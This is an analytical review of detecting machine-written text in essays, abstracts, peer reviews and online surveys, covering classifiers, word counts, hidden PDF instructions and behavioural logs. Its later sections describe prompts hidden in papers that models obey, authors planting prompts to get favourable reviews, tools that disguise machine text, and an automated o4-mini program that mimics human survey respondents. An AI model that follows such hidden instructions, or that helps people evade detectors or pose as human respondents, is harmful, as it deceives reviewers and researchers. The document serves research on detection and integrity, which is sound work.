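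A 2026 test by the research institute Epoch AI used 495 passages of about 500 words each, written by 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none as machine-generated. Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%), 16 of them fiction. Even with no errors in 495 passages, a detector's true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or somewhat higher here because each author contributed five passages.

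Published writing by famous authors may be an easy test for a classifier, because the vendor could have trained it on the same texts. The admissions essays that Isley and colleagues studied avoid this problem. They came from nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, submitted from 2020 to 2025, each with at least five essays. In the three admission rounds before applicants could have used ChatGPT, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram from 0.3%. In 2025, GPTZero flagged 56% of applicants, although the programme forbade AI.

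Isley and colleagues got these low rates by counting only the label "AI", and for GPTZero only when it came with high confidence. When they also counted "mixed" labels and labels with lower confidence, GPTZero's false positive rate per essay rose tenfold. When they stripped headers and essay questions from the files before the analysis, 865 essays changed from AI to another label. A screener who uploads a whole PDF, including the cover page and the assignment text, may be testing text that the student didn't write.

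Pangram's false alarms were even rarer in two larger tests. Nakajima and Mizuno ran it on 5,000 of the old *PNAS* abstracts, and it flagged one. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram's version 4 flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period that should contain almost no machine text.

| Test | Human text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
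| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 passages from before 2020 | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Epoch AI | 495 passages by 99 authors | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Isley and colleagues | Applicants 2020–2022, all essays | 0.3% | 0.8% | not tested |
| Nakajima and Mizuno | 5,000 abstracts, 2009–2018 | 0.02% | not tested | not tested |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 web pages | 0.01% | not tested | not tested |

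Classifiers are more likely to wrongly flag human writing when the text is very short, as survey answers and brief reviews often are. For passages under 50 words, Jabarian and Imas found false positive rates of up to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero.

Relying on human judgment instead of classifiers doesn't protect honest writers either. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to guess which of 100 essays were machine-generated. About three in ten of their guesses differed from GPTZero's results. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, and the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether GPTZero had flagged the essay.

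### Why recent abstracts are not a clean control

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*. They ran Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither tool flagged any abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 14.9% of those from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. They compare these figures with the vendors' advertised false positive rates of under 1%, but warn that the flags are not confirmed false positives, since the abstracts' authors may have used AI.

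Many of those authors probably did use a model. Nakajima and Mizuno cite one estimate that models helped write at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and another of up to 22% for computer science papers. Pangram flagged none of the 306 older abstracts, which implies a false positive rate of at most about 1%. If academics who write without models still write as they did ten years ago, at least nine in ten of Pangram's flags on the recent abstracts are correct.

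Karr and colleagues stress that the tools' results differ by discipline. Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology abstracts and 2% of the chemistry ones. But it flagged none of the 74 older theology abstracts, so theological prose alone does not trigger it. Pangram can also detect machine text in chemistry. When a model reworded the recent abstracts, Pangram flagged 74% of the results in chemistry and 92% in theology, a far smaller gap. Theologians may therefore use chatbots on their abstracts more than chemists do.

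The assumption that unaided writing hasn't changed is harder to defend, because people now read a great deal of machine text and may pick up its habits. Old documents can't show how often a classifier flags someone who writes unaided in 2026 but has absorbed some of ChatGPT's style. Measuring that rate would require new writing from people observed while they wrote.

For most purposes, though, a clean control is a set of texts from before November 2022 whose dates the tester has confirmed. Epoch AI, for example, took its passages from archived copies of web pages. The texts should match the work under scrutiny in genre, length and kind of author, and the vendor should not have trained on them. A recent text without proof of how the author wrote it doesn't qualify, even if it appeared in a good journal.

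### What classifiers miss

Classifiers catch nearly all text that a model writes from a short request. Epoch AI had three models write 297 passages on given topics. Among the classifiers tested, Pangram missed none, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two (0.7%). When the models imitated a particular author's style, Pangram missed 10% of the passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%. The miss rate was highest for scientific writing, at 24% to 29%.

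Epoch AI counted a "mixed" verdict on these passages as a miss, which is strict, since an editor would probably examine such a paper more closely. Counting "mixed" verdicts as detections lowers the miss rate for imitations to 6% for Pangram and 9% for GPTZero.

Detectors also miss more text when the author supplies the content and the model only words it. When Karr and colleagues had a model write new abstracts from the papers, Pangram missed fewer than 3%. When the model reworded the author's own abstract, Pangram missed 36% for the older papers and 20% for the recent ones. GPTZero missed about 15% of the new abstracts and more than half of the reworded ones. Most researchers who use a chatbot already have results and a draft, so the higher miss rates are the better guide for journals. The lower rates are a better guide for essays and reviews generated from a one-sentence request.

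Karr and colleagues, by contrast, regard the reworded abstracts as honest work with permitted help, so they interpret the same result, a flag rate of 64% to 80% for Pangram, as evidence that the tool penalizes acceptable editing. However, they asked the model for better prose with at least some changes, which goes beyond correcting grammar. Under a ban on AI, most of those flags would be correct.

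The miss rate also depends heavily on which model wrote the text. Nakajima and Mizuno used 23 model versions, released between June 2023 and August 2026, to rewrite the same abstracts. Pangram missed 6.5% of one version's rewrites and 79.8% of another's. Newer versions were not consistently harder to catch. The miss rate also varied by field, from 27% in the social sciences to 45% in the health sciences.

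Nakajima and Mizuno trained classifiers on text from a vendor's earlier models and tested them on the next one. The classifiers caught at least 85% of the rewrites by 18 of 20 new versions. They caught only 27% of those by GPT-5 and 3.8% of those by the newest model in the study, although they had caught more than 99% for that vendor's previous version. Classifiers trained on the latest models also missed text by older ones, which authors still use.

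The collapses came where vocabulary changed most. Nakajima and Mizuno measured this with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the word frequencies P and Q of two sets of texts:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much word frequencies differ between two sets of texts. It is 0 if each word is equally frequent in both sets and 1 if the sets share no words. Across pairs of models, a classifier trained on one model's text tended to catch less of the other's when the divergence between them was larger (rank correlation −0.85). An institution could run this comparison on sample texts whenever a new model comes out, and retest its classifier if the divergence is large.

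Adding a classifier for every model also adds false positives. When Nakajima and Mizuno ran 23 classifiers side by side, each with a false positive rate of 1%, at least one of them flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, because they mostly made different mistakes. A single classifier trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged only 0.8%, but missed a third of the newest model's rewrites. Pangram's single false flag in 5,000 suggests that its makers chose to miss some machine-generated text rather than wrongly flag human work. A screener can therefore give considerable weight to Pangram's flags but very little to its clean results.

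These figures can go out of date quickly. On 30 September 2026, weeks before Nakajima and Mizuno's paper appeared, Pangram retired the version they had tested.

### Text that someone has disguised

Some companies sell tools that rewrite machine text so that classifiers take it for human writing. Jabarian and Imas tried one in 2025. GPTZero missed about half or more of the rewritten text, while Pangram still caught nearly all of the longer passages. Karr and colleagues tried a different tool in 2026, and both Pangram and GPTZero missed more than 96% of the disguised abstracts. The tools, texts and classifier versions all differed between the studies, so it isn't clear which change mattered most. A vendor's claim that its classifier withstands disguise applies to the tools the vendor has tried.

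People who disguise machine-generated text risk damaging its content. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their scientific meaning. Wang and colleagues ran a narrower, automated check of whether the output of 11 commercial tools preserved the numbers, names and quoted phrases in the source. Depending on the tool, 35% to 65% of the documents containing such details had at least one changed or dropped. Quoted phrases were affected most, but many were sample wording or technical terms, so changing them did not always make the text false. For numbers and names alone, the share was 11% to 58%.

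Wang and colleagues also tested whether the tools that evaded detection best did the most damage, and found no reliable trade-off. The correlation between keeping the facts and evading detection was −0.46, with a confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.08. The estimate leans towards a trade-off, and the study could easily have missed a real one because it had only 11 tools and 20 usable documents for each. But the tools that evaded detection least also altered about half of their documents, so the damage seems to come from rewriting itself.

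A screener can't count on a successful disguise to spoil the text. To hide the machine style, a user has to buy a tool and, if they care about accuracy, spend an hour comparing the result with the original. If they skip the comparison, their text passes the classifier with more errors than it had before, which is the worst outcome for a journal mainly concerned about unchecked output. But an editor can still verify those errors, whatever the classifier reported. For example, the editor can show anyone that a quotation doesn't match its source or that a figure in the abstract contradicts the results.

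### Writers who learned English later

The 2023 finding that detectors flag most essays by Chinese students is out of date for the leading commercial tools, though it is still widely repeated. Isley and colleagues found no higher false positive rate among international applicants, or among applicants who had submitted TOEFL or IELTS scores. Pangram reports a false positive rate of 0.032% for people who write English as a second language, against 0.01% overall, and considers the difference insignificant. On documents of more than 300 words, it puts the rate for its competitor Turnitin at 1.4% for second-language writers and 1.3% for native speakers. Pangram sells a detector, so it has an interest in these figures.

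Al Ali and colleagues tested three kinds of detector on Czech and found no systematic bias there either. They also explained why perplexity had misled people in English. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, while grammatical mistakes make it less so, and among learners of English vocabulary had the stronger effect. Czech has a more complicated grammar, and there the mistakes had the stronger effect, so learners' essays were less predictable to a model than those of native speakers.

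HEPI's *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, an August 2026 article from a British higher-education think tank, takes the opposing view. It argues that false positive rates vary widely with the tool, the sample and the settings, and are highest for students who learned English later. The first claim is well supported. Park and colleagues found rates from 0% to 100% among free detectors, and showed that these detectors respond to style even when the author stays the same. After a human editor corrected the manuscripts, one detector's false positive rate rose from 25% to 32% and another's fell from 17% to 8%. The second claim fits the detectors of 2023 and some free ones today, but not the evidence on Pangram and GPTZero. That evidence has a gap, however, because applicants to a competitive American master's programme write better English than many undergraduates.

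Other groups of writers have been studied less. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, compared about 60,000 Reddit posts from autism forums and general ones. OpenAI's 2019 detector flagged 1.9% of the posts from autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Because the detector is that old, the result doesn't establish whether current tools have the same bias.

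Non-native writers are now at greater risk from correct flags than from false ones. In the study by Isley and colleagues, GPTZero flagged 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones in 2025. Because false positive rates are so low, most of that gap must reflect real use. People who write in a second language have the most to gain from a chatbot that polishes their prose. Where the rules allow such polishing, a screener who treats every flag as misconduct will mostly accuse these writers of something they were entitled to do.

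### Counting words across a whole collection

To answer questions about a whole field, such as how many papers in a year had help from a model, researchers can count words that models overuse instead of using classifiers. They extend the trend in the share of papers containing a word before ChatGPT to estimate the share expected now, q. If p is the actual share now, the excess is the difference p − q or the ratio p/q.

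*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports that a verb meaning "go beyond" appeared in 12.2% of Korean abstracts in 2026, about four times the 3.0% expected from the 2018 to 2022 trend. As a check, the study ran the same calculation for 2022, before ChatGPT could have had any effect, and found practically no excess for this word.

*Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) counts papers that have suspect words in the title or abstract. For one group of these words, the earlier trend predicted 1,973,561 such papers in 2024. There were 2,335,234, a surplus of 361,673, or 6% of all papers that year. Ordinary control words showed almost no surplus, which suggests that the growth of publishing does not explain the result.

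An estimate based on a single word is too low because many machine-written abstracts don't contain that word, so researchers combine words. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) averages the excess for a group of rare words and a group of common ones, and estimates that models influenced 15.3% of civil engineering abstracts in 2024.

These methods suit populations because individual quirks average out over thousands of papers. An author who has always liked "intricate" adds to both the earlier level and the present one, so subtracting one from the other cancels the habit. A single paper has no earlier level to subtract. Common words are also useless for judging a single paper because they were already frequent before chatbots were widely used. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in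 all fields?*, found that "enhance", "crucial", "comprehensive" and "robust" each appeared in 17% to 30% of articles from 2021. If the words occurred independently of one another, about two thirds of those articles, nearly all of them written without a chatbot, contained at least one.

Rarer words look more convincing, and one of the formulas that Thelwall and Kousha use invites misreading. They searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 words, and for each word they calculated

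(share of articles in 2025 − share in 2021) / share in 2025

The word "underscores" rose from 0.8% to 22.8% of articles, which gives an estimated probability of 0.97 that a model is responsible for the word, assuming nothing else changed how people write. Like Zhao and colleagues' probability for unmatched references, this figure is an average. It is weak evidence about any one author, who may already have been writing "underscores" in 2015 or have learned it from colleagues' recent papers. Comparing the article with the author's older papers would be more informative.

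The method also shows where models are used most. Thelwall and Kousha found the largest increases in social science, environmental science and electronic engineering, and smaller ones in the life sciences. Other word counts show that authors use models in the body of papers as well as in abstracts. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) reports that 20 marker words became about 130% more frequent in both between 2015 and 2025.

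Word lists go out of date, however. "Delve" appeared in 0.5% of MDPI articles in 2021, 4.9% in 2024 and 2.1% in 2025. Thelwall and Kousha saw 30 of their 80 words decline in 2025, while others kept rising, including "underscore", which went from 11.7% to 21.0%. The earlier fall in abstracts that Geng and Trotta reported suggests that authors were deleting words they had read about. But models' vocabulary changes too, as Nakajima and Mizuno showed, so some words probably declined because newer models use them less.

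Word counts can't separate these causes, but researchers can still estimate a whole field's use of models if they draw up a new word list from recent papers each time. Counting only "delve" would suggest that authors used models less in 2025 than in 2024, while most of the other words suggest they used them more.

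## Hidden instructions that reveal machine-written reviews

Classifiers and word counts depend on patterns that models happen to produce. For peer reviews, conference organisers can get stronger evidence, because they supply the file that each reviewer reads and can hide an instruction in it that people won't notice but a language model will process. If a reviewer gives the paper to a chatbot and pastes the answer into the review form, the review will usually contain wording that the organisers chose.

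### How the check works

Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, set out the method. ICML used a version of it in 2026 on the reviewers who had agreed to use no language model. It has five steps:

1. The organisers compile a long list of phrases. ICML's list had 170,000.
2. A program draws phrases from the list at random for each paper. ICML drew two.
3. The program adds an invisible instruction to the paper's PDF, directing any model that reads it to include those phrases in a review.
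4. When the reviews arrive, the organisers search each one for the phrases drawn for that paper.
5. A person reads every review that contains them.

The last step is there because a reviewer who discovers the hidden text may quote it in order to report it.

The random draw in the second step does most to protect honest reviewers, because they don't know which phrases belong to a paper and can match them only by luck, whatever their writing habits. Rao and colleagues give three reasons against the simpler method of picking one phrase that hardly anyone wrote in past reviews. A phrase that is rare on average may be one reviewer's habit, and the check would then falsely accuse that person every time. People's writing also changes, so old reviews are a poor guide to new ones. And a large conference checks tens of thousands of reviews, so even a tiny error rate produces some false accusations.

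### The chance of a wrong flag

Suppose an honest review contains m of the N phrases on the list. If the organisers draw one phrase at random, the chance that the review contains it is m/N. This holds whether the reviewer's style is plain, odd or strongly influenced by ChatGPT.

When the organisers draw two phrases from a list of N and require both, they are choosing one of N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs. A list of 170,000 phrases gives about 14.4 billion pairs, so the chance of drawing any given pair is about one in 14.4 billion. This agrees with the statement by Agarwal and colleagues, the ICML organisers, that the chance is below one in ten billion.

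That is not yet the chance of a wrong accusation, because a review can contain several listed phrases, and ICML checked about 53,000 reviews under the ban. A review with m listed phrases contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs. Adding up the chances for all reviews gives an upper limit:

P(at least one wrong flag) ≤ Σ [mᵢ(mᵢ − 1)/2] / 14.4 billion

If every honest review contained exactly two listed phrases, the limit would be about one in 270,000. With eight phrases, each review would have 28 pairs, and the limit would be 28 × 53,000 / 14.4 billion, or 0.0001. Agarwal and colleagues report this figure for the chance of wrongly flagging even one review. They don't show their working, so the figure of eight phrases per review is an inference from their result.

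Requiring the second phrase greatly reduces the expected number of wrong flags. If ICML had drawn only one phrase, with the same eight listed phrases per review, it should have expected 8 × 53,000 / 170,000, or about 2.5, wrong flags.

With a false-positive limit of 0.0001 across the whole batch, the chance of wrongly flagging any one human-written review is about one in 500 million. Even if the check caught only one machine-written review in a hundred, a flag would have a likelihood ratio of about five million, so the base rate would hardly matter. The check in the first section's example had a ratio of 90.

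The calculation accounts only for coincidence. It also assumes the organisers recorded the draw before reading any reviews, since anyone who had read a review could pick two phrases it already contains.

A match shows that a model read the PDF and that some of its output ended up in the review, but not how much of the review the model wrote or whether the reviewer also read the paper. Neither question mattered under ICML's ban, because any use of a model was a violation.

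### What ICML found

The organisers found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers, all of whom had agreed to the ban. That was about 1.5% of the reviews under the ban and about 1% of all reviews. A person checked every case, and the organisers did not use a text classifier.

ICML deleted the 795 reviews. Fifty-one reviewers had the phrases in more than half of their reviews, and ICML deleted all of their reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 were "reciprocal" reviewers, meaning authors who had to review other papers in return for submitting their own. ICML rejected the 497 papers that had required them to review, about 2% of all submissions.

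The organisers ran the same search on reviews written under the milder policy, which let reviewers use a model to understand a paper or polish a review but not to judge the paper. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that the search flagged about 2.9% of roughly 34,000 reviews. ICML took no action on these. The phrases are just as unlikely to appear by chance under either policy, but they prove a violation only under the ban, because under the milder policy a reviewer could legitimately have given the paper to a chatbot and then had the same chatbot polish a finished review.

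### Why the count is a floor

The check can catch a reviewer only if the model follows the hidden instruction and the phrases remain in the submitted review. In ICML's tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. Rao and colleagues had found that success depends on what the model has to write. With their best combination, an invented citation appeared in 98.6% of reviews on average, but one model included a requested technical term only 45% of the time.

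Agarwal and colleagues say that the check is not difficult to get round, particularly once people know of it, and it was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. They expected it to catch only the most careless copying. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reaches the same judgement. The check therefore found its 795 cases after every reviewer had had a chance to hear of it, and reviewers at the next conference will have heard more. Most of the error rates in earlier sections, by contrast, come from tests on people who had no reason to adapt.

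Kim and colleagues, who include several of the ICML organisers, measured model use in two other ways. They surveyed reviewers anonymously after the review process ended and ran Pangram on a sample of reviews.

| Measure | Reviewers under the ban | Reviewers allowed limited use |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who reported using a model | 22.5% | 91.5% |
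| Reviews that Pangram did not label human-written | 51.8% | 64.6% |

The Pangram figures come from reviewers who had accepted either policy. The organisers assigned these reviewers to a policy at random, so the ban caused the gap between the two columns. The rate under the ban is still very high, though it includes reviews that Pangram labelled "mixed".

By a rough estimate, the check caught one in six of the reviewers who broke the ban. About 63% of ICML's 17,886 reviewers, or 11,300 people, were under the ban, and the check caught 506 of them, or 4.5%. The survey excluded those 506, and 22.5% of the remaining reviewers who answered admitted using a model. Together, these figures suggest that about 26% broke the ban. Only about 7% of reviewers answered the survey, and the best-rated ones were overrepresented, but correcting for the overrepresentation raised the share who admitted using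 a model only to 23.3%.

Much of the gap comes from uses that the check can't detect. The most common uses in the survey, across both policies, were polishing the reviewer's own text and understanding the paper. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to explain a theorem and then writes the review unaided has broken the ban, but the review won't contain the telltale phrase.

The absence of the phrases from a review is therefore almost no evidence that the reviewer obeyed the rule. *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026) makes the same point about take-home assignments. The hidden text is meant to give teachers a reliable sign of copying, but the absence of that sign does not show that the student did the work.

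### Ordinary phrases and the NeurIPS case

NeurIPS also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the phrases the instructions asked for included "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper". A person could easily write either phrase. Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same instruction in all four papers she reviewed and in the reviewers' copy of her own paper.

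Organisers have a reason to prefer ordinary phrases, since a reviewer is more likely to notice and delete a strange one. Rao and colleagues measured how often such phrases would wrongly flag honest reviews, using 10,022 reviews from ICLR 2021 that people wrote before ChatGPT existed and for papers with no hidden text. The last column below scales their averages to a conference with 53,000 honest reviews.

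| What the model has to include | Length of the list | Average number of listed items in an honest review | Expected wrong flags in 53,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rare technical term | 1,000 | 4.56 | 242 |
| A set opening of five parts, such as "This paper explores the key aspect" | 1,200 | 0.012 | 0.5 |
| An invented citation | 109,989 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| ICML's two phrases | 14.4 billion pairs | 28 pairs (inferred) | 0.0001 |

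Rao and colleagues chose the technical terms from the least used keywords of ICLR 2024 papers, yet 99.8% of the old reviews contained at least one of them. When the listed phrases are common, honest reviews contain more of them, which weakens the guarantee, especially if the list is short.

A test can avoid wrong flags by excluding reviews that contain many of the listed phrases, but it then misses more of the machine-written ones. Rao and colleagues added 100 machine-written reviews to the 2021 set. With the chance of even one wrong flag limited to 5%, their test caught only four of these reviews using technical terms. Using invented citations, it caught 92 under a much stricter limit of 0.1%.

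Ordinary phrases can still work if they are drawn at random from a long list. The openings in the second row of the table are as bland as the NeurIPS phrases, yet at a conference of ICML's size they would produce about one wrong flag in two years. If every NeurIPS paper carried the same instruction, as Atito's five did, there was no draw, and the false positive rate is the share of honest reviewers who write those phrases anyway. Suppose that 2% of honest reviews contain each phrase and that the two occur independently. Both would then appear in 0.04% of honest reviews, or 20 out of 50,000. The same people would also be wrongly flagged repeatedly, since someone who habitually writes both phrases would match on every paper.

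NeurIPS may have had better safeguards than this. Its organising committee told The Transmitter that it couldn't discuss the instructions in detail without making them less effective, so outsiders don't know how many phrases it used or what it required before acting on a match. One reviewer's papers are also a very small sample.

### A control group for common phrases

An organiser whose hidden instructions used common phrases can find out how often people write them unprompted. Reviews from before ChatGPT are the easiest source, but reviewers' language has changed since then. A better method is to leave the hidden text out of a random selection of papers and count the phrases in their reviews. If the phrases appear in a share c of these control reviews and a share t of the others, the instruction accounts for about (t − c)/t of the matches in the others. With t at 1.5% and c at 0.04%, that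 is 97%.

Models will have written some of the control reviews, and they often use phrases like "addresses the central challenge" even without an instruction. So c will probably be higher than the rate among honest reviewers, and this error favours the reviewers.

A control group also has to be large. If none of 10,000 control reviews contained the phrases, the true rate could still be about 0.03%, which would mean 15 wrong flags in 50,000 reviews. And c is an average, so a reviewer with an unusual habit could be wrongly flagged even if c is low. Checking that person's reviews of control papers would help, but most reviewers review only a handful of papers.

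Drawing different phrases for each paper solves these problems without leaving any paper unprotected. The reviews of all the other papers then serve as the control group for any one paper's phrases, and the organisers can calculate the limit on wrong flags instead of estimating it. NeurIPS could evidently vary conditions from paper to paper, because in a separate experiment it randomly assigned participating reviewers, for each paper, to work either unassisted or with a chatbot it provided. The papers in the unassisted group would be a suitable control only if they did not contain the hidden text.

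### Objections and replies

Some reviewers object to the trap itself, even if it is accurate. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, wrote that a trap that "presumes bad faith" damages the relationship on which reviewing depends. Atito told The Transmitter that the hidden instructions may filter out some bad reviews but won't solve the larger problems of peer review. Atito also said that reviewers get too much of the blame because they are the most visible point of failure.

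The hidden text can also harm authors. Auer at first rejected one of the eight NeurIPS papers he was reviewing because he thought its authors had planted the instruction. He withdrew the flag after finding similar text in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit, and he suspects that other reviewers never found out that the authors were not responsible. His first conclusion was reasonable, because authors do hide instructions to obtain favourable reviews, and some of these have ended up in print, as the headline of Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* (2026) indicates. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook forbids this, so a conscientious reviewer who found hidden text had good reason to report it.

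The NeurIPS committee says it replied to every reviewer who noticed the hidden text and asked them not to penalise the paper. That can't help when a reviewer marks a paper down without telling anyone. Organisers would protect authors better by announcing beforehand that they may have added hidden text, and they need not reveal the phrases. This would make the check less effective, but ICML still caught 506 people after its method had become public.

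Supporters reply that reviewers had accepted the rule in advance. ICML assigned the ban only to people who had chosen it or had said that either policy suited them. Before reviewing began, ICML published a policy warning that reviewers who broke the rule could have their own papers rejected. At NeurIPS, the review form included a statement that the reviewer had followed the conference's rules on language models. This is a good answer to reviewers who broke the ban and complain of being caught, but a weaker one to Auer, who objects to how the organisers treated the people who kept their word. ICML's policy also didn't mention hidden text.

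Reviewers seem divided. Nihar Shah, who helped to invent the method and was ICML's scientific integrity chair, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of reviewers who paste in machine-written text. In the survey by Kim and colleagues, several respondents praised the check but called it "already obsolete", since both reviewers and newer models could get round it. Many wanted conferences to hold reviewers responsible for what they sign instead of policing which tools they use. Others suggested a chatbot run by the conference that would record how reviewers used it.

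Enforcing a ban may do little to change which papers a conference accepts. Kim and colleagues compared papers that ICML had randomly moved to the ban with papers that stayed under the milder policy. Of the papers under the ban, 27.0% were accepted, compared with 26.5% of the others, and the average scores were almost identical. This comparison probably understates the effect of a ban that everyone obeyed, since many reviewers under the ban used models anyway. It also doesn't measure the effect on confidentiality, which is one of the two reasons NeurIPS gives for its rule. A reviewer who uploads an unpublished paper to an outside chatbot breaks the authors' trust even if the review is fair.

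## Turnaround times, submission patterns and writing records

Hidden instructions catch only people who give the organisers' file to a model. Journals, conferences and survey companies also have behavioural records, such as when a reviewer first opened a paper, how many manuscripts an author submitted, or which keys a respondent pressed. These signals don't depend on wording, so a new model with a different vocabulary doesn't weaken them. But most of them have innocent explanations, and some disappear once people know they are being monitored.

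### How fast is too fast

Some work takes a minimum amount of time. For a peer review, a screener can estimate it by dividing the paper's length W by a reading speed r, and adding the review's length L divided by a typing speed t:

T = W/r + L/t

Reading a 10,000-word paper at 250 words a minute takes 40 minutes, and typing a 500-word review at 50 words a minute takes another ten. A review of that length submitted six minutes after the reviewer first opened such a paper needs an explanation.

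Screeners should assume fast reading and typing, because reviewers skim. Someone who reads only 6,000 words of main text at 500 words a minute and types a 500-word review at 50 words a minute needs 22 minutes, so a 25-minute gap doesn't show that a machine wrote the review. Six minutes is too short for a review of that length, since typing alone would require 83 words a minute and leave no time to read. But a careless reviewer could write three dismissive sentences from the abstract in six minutes without a machine.

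A long review filed very fast can still be honest. The reviewer may have read a preprint or a colleague's copy before opening the file on the conference site, or may have reviewed the same paper for another conference and reused their notes. The time stamps may also show only when reviews were filed. Someone who reads five papers over a week and submits all five reviews on Sunday evening will seem to have written each in a few minutes. Reviewers in these situations can usually produce notes or an annotated copy, so it makes sense to ask for these before drawing conclusions.

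A reviewer can easily hide a fast turnaround by waiting before filing, without changing the review. Once reviewers know that organisers check turnaround times, most of those still flagged will be people who had no reason to think about their time stamps.

### Timing in online surveys

Researchers have studied timing most closely among crowd workers, who answer questionnaires and do short tasks for small payments on platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk). These workers have a financial reason to hurry, and researchers can record what happens on the survey page.

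Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, had MTurk workers summarise abstracts and estimated from keystrokes and a text classifier that 33% to 46% of them used a language model. Chatbots summarise well, and Veselovsky and colleagues warned that the figure might not hold for other tasks. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that around 30% of workers used a model when given no instructions about it. Asking workers not to use a model and making models harder to use, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that by about half.

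Survey researchers have long discarded answers from people who finish much faster than everyone else. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tested whether this would catch people who use chatbots. In July and August 2025 they paid 250 people to answer questions about drones and privacy, and recorded timing, mouse clicks, typing, and switches to other browser tabs. They suspected respondents who did any of the following:

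- copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere;
- pasted something for every open-ended question;
- admitted to using a model.

Of the 199 people who could copy and paste, 46 met this definition. Their median time was 606.5 seconds, against 372.0 for the others, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .118). A rule that discards the fastest respondents would have missed most of them.

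However, based on the percentages Xu and Malkin report, 41 of the 46 suspects were on MTurk, while 145 of the 153 others were on Prolific. Any difference between suspects and others is therefore largely a difference between MTurk and Prolific workers. Xu and Malkin also had no independent proof of who had used a model.

Switching tabs was also a poor sign. Flagging people who left the survey page at least once per open-ended question correctly classified 79.9% of respondents, but flagging nobody would have correctly classified 76.9%, because only 46 of the 199 were suspects. The number of mouse clicks was nearly identical for suspects and other respondents.

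Copying and pasting was more informative, but only when repeated. Almost a third of respondents (30.7%) copied or pasted at least once, but people also do this to look up a word or move a sentence. One pasted answer included "Ask ChatGPT", a label from the chatbot's interface. The respondent deleted the label before submitting, so it appeared only in the log.

An even simpler check compares the number of keystrokes with the length of the answer, since nobody types a 400-character answer with 30 keystrokes. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* describes this check on 928 Prolific participants between May and July 2025. A program flagged anyone who pasted text or typed far too little, and a person then checked whether the recorded keystrokes could have produced the answer. About 9% had submitted text that they could not have typed on the page. This check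 resembles the lower bound on reading time but is much firmer, because the log records the typing itself and not just the elapsed time. It can't distinguish a chatbot's answer from one that the participant dictated or drafted in another program.

These 9% scored up to 1.5 standard deviations better than the others, so a researcher who kept only the best answers would have kept many of theirs.

Blocking copy and paste can make the data worse. When Xu and Malkin disabled it for 51 MTurk workers, 29.4% gave useless answers to open-ended questions, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Keystroke data were missing for 13.7%, probably because those workers had tampered with the page. Asking people not to use AI may work better. None of the 50 Prolific participants who were asked counted as suspects, compared with four of the 50 who were not, but a difference that small could easily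 be due to chance.

### Automated respondents

A program can now fill in a whole questionnaire without a person pasting in answers. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes one built on OpenAI's o4-mini model. The program gives each simulated respondent an age, education, income and home state, and keeps later answers consistent with earlier ones. It also imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to expose careless respondents.

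That figure is about attention checks. The program was designed to respond with humanlike timing, but the 6,000 trials did not measure how well this deceives a timing check. Still, a limit on completion time can do little against a program whose maker decides how long it takes.

Failing an attention check may now suggest that a respondent is human. If 5% of attentive people and 0.2% of automated respondents answer a question wrongly, a wrong answer is 25 times as common among people as among programs. A researcher who discards everyone who fails would then remove some of the people and keep nearly all the programs.

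Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier than staying on a managed panel. Companies such as Prolific keep long-term records of each respondent's identity, devices and behaviour, and an automated respondent would have to build a credible account history without looking like the other accounts its owner runs. Rothschild and colleagues add that nobody can check the result because Westwood withheld the program's code. One of the group works for Prolific and another used to advise it, and *PNAS*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected the reply. Their argument is still a good one, since Westwood showed what a program can do but did not show how many such programs are answering surveys.

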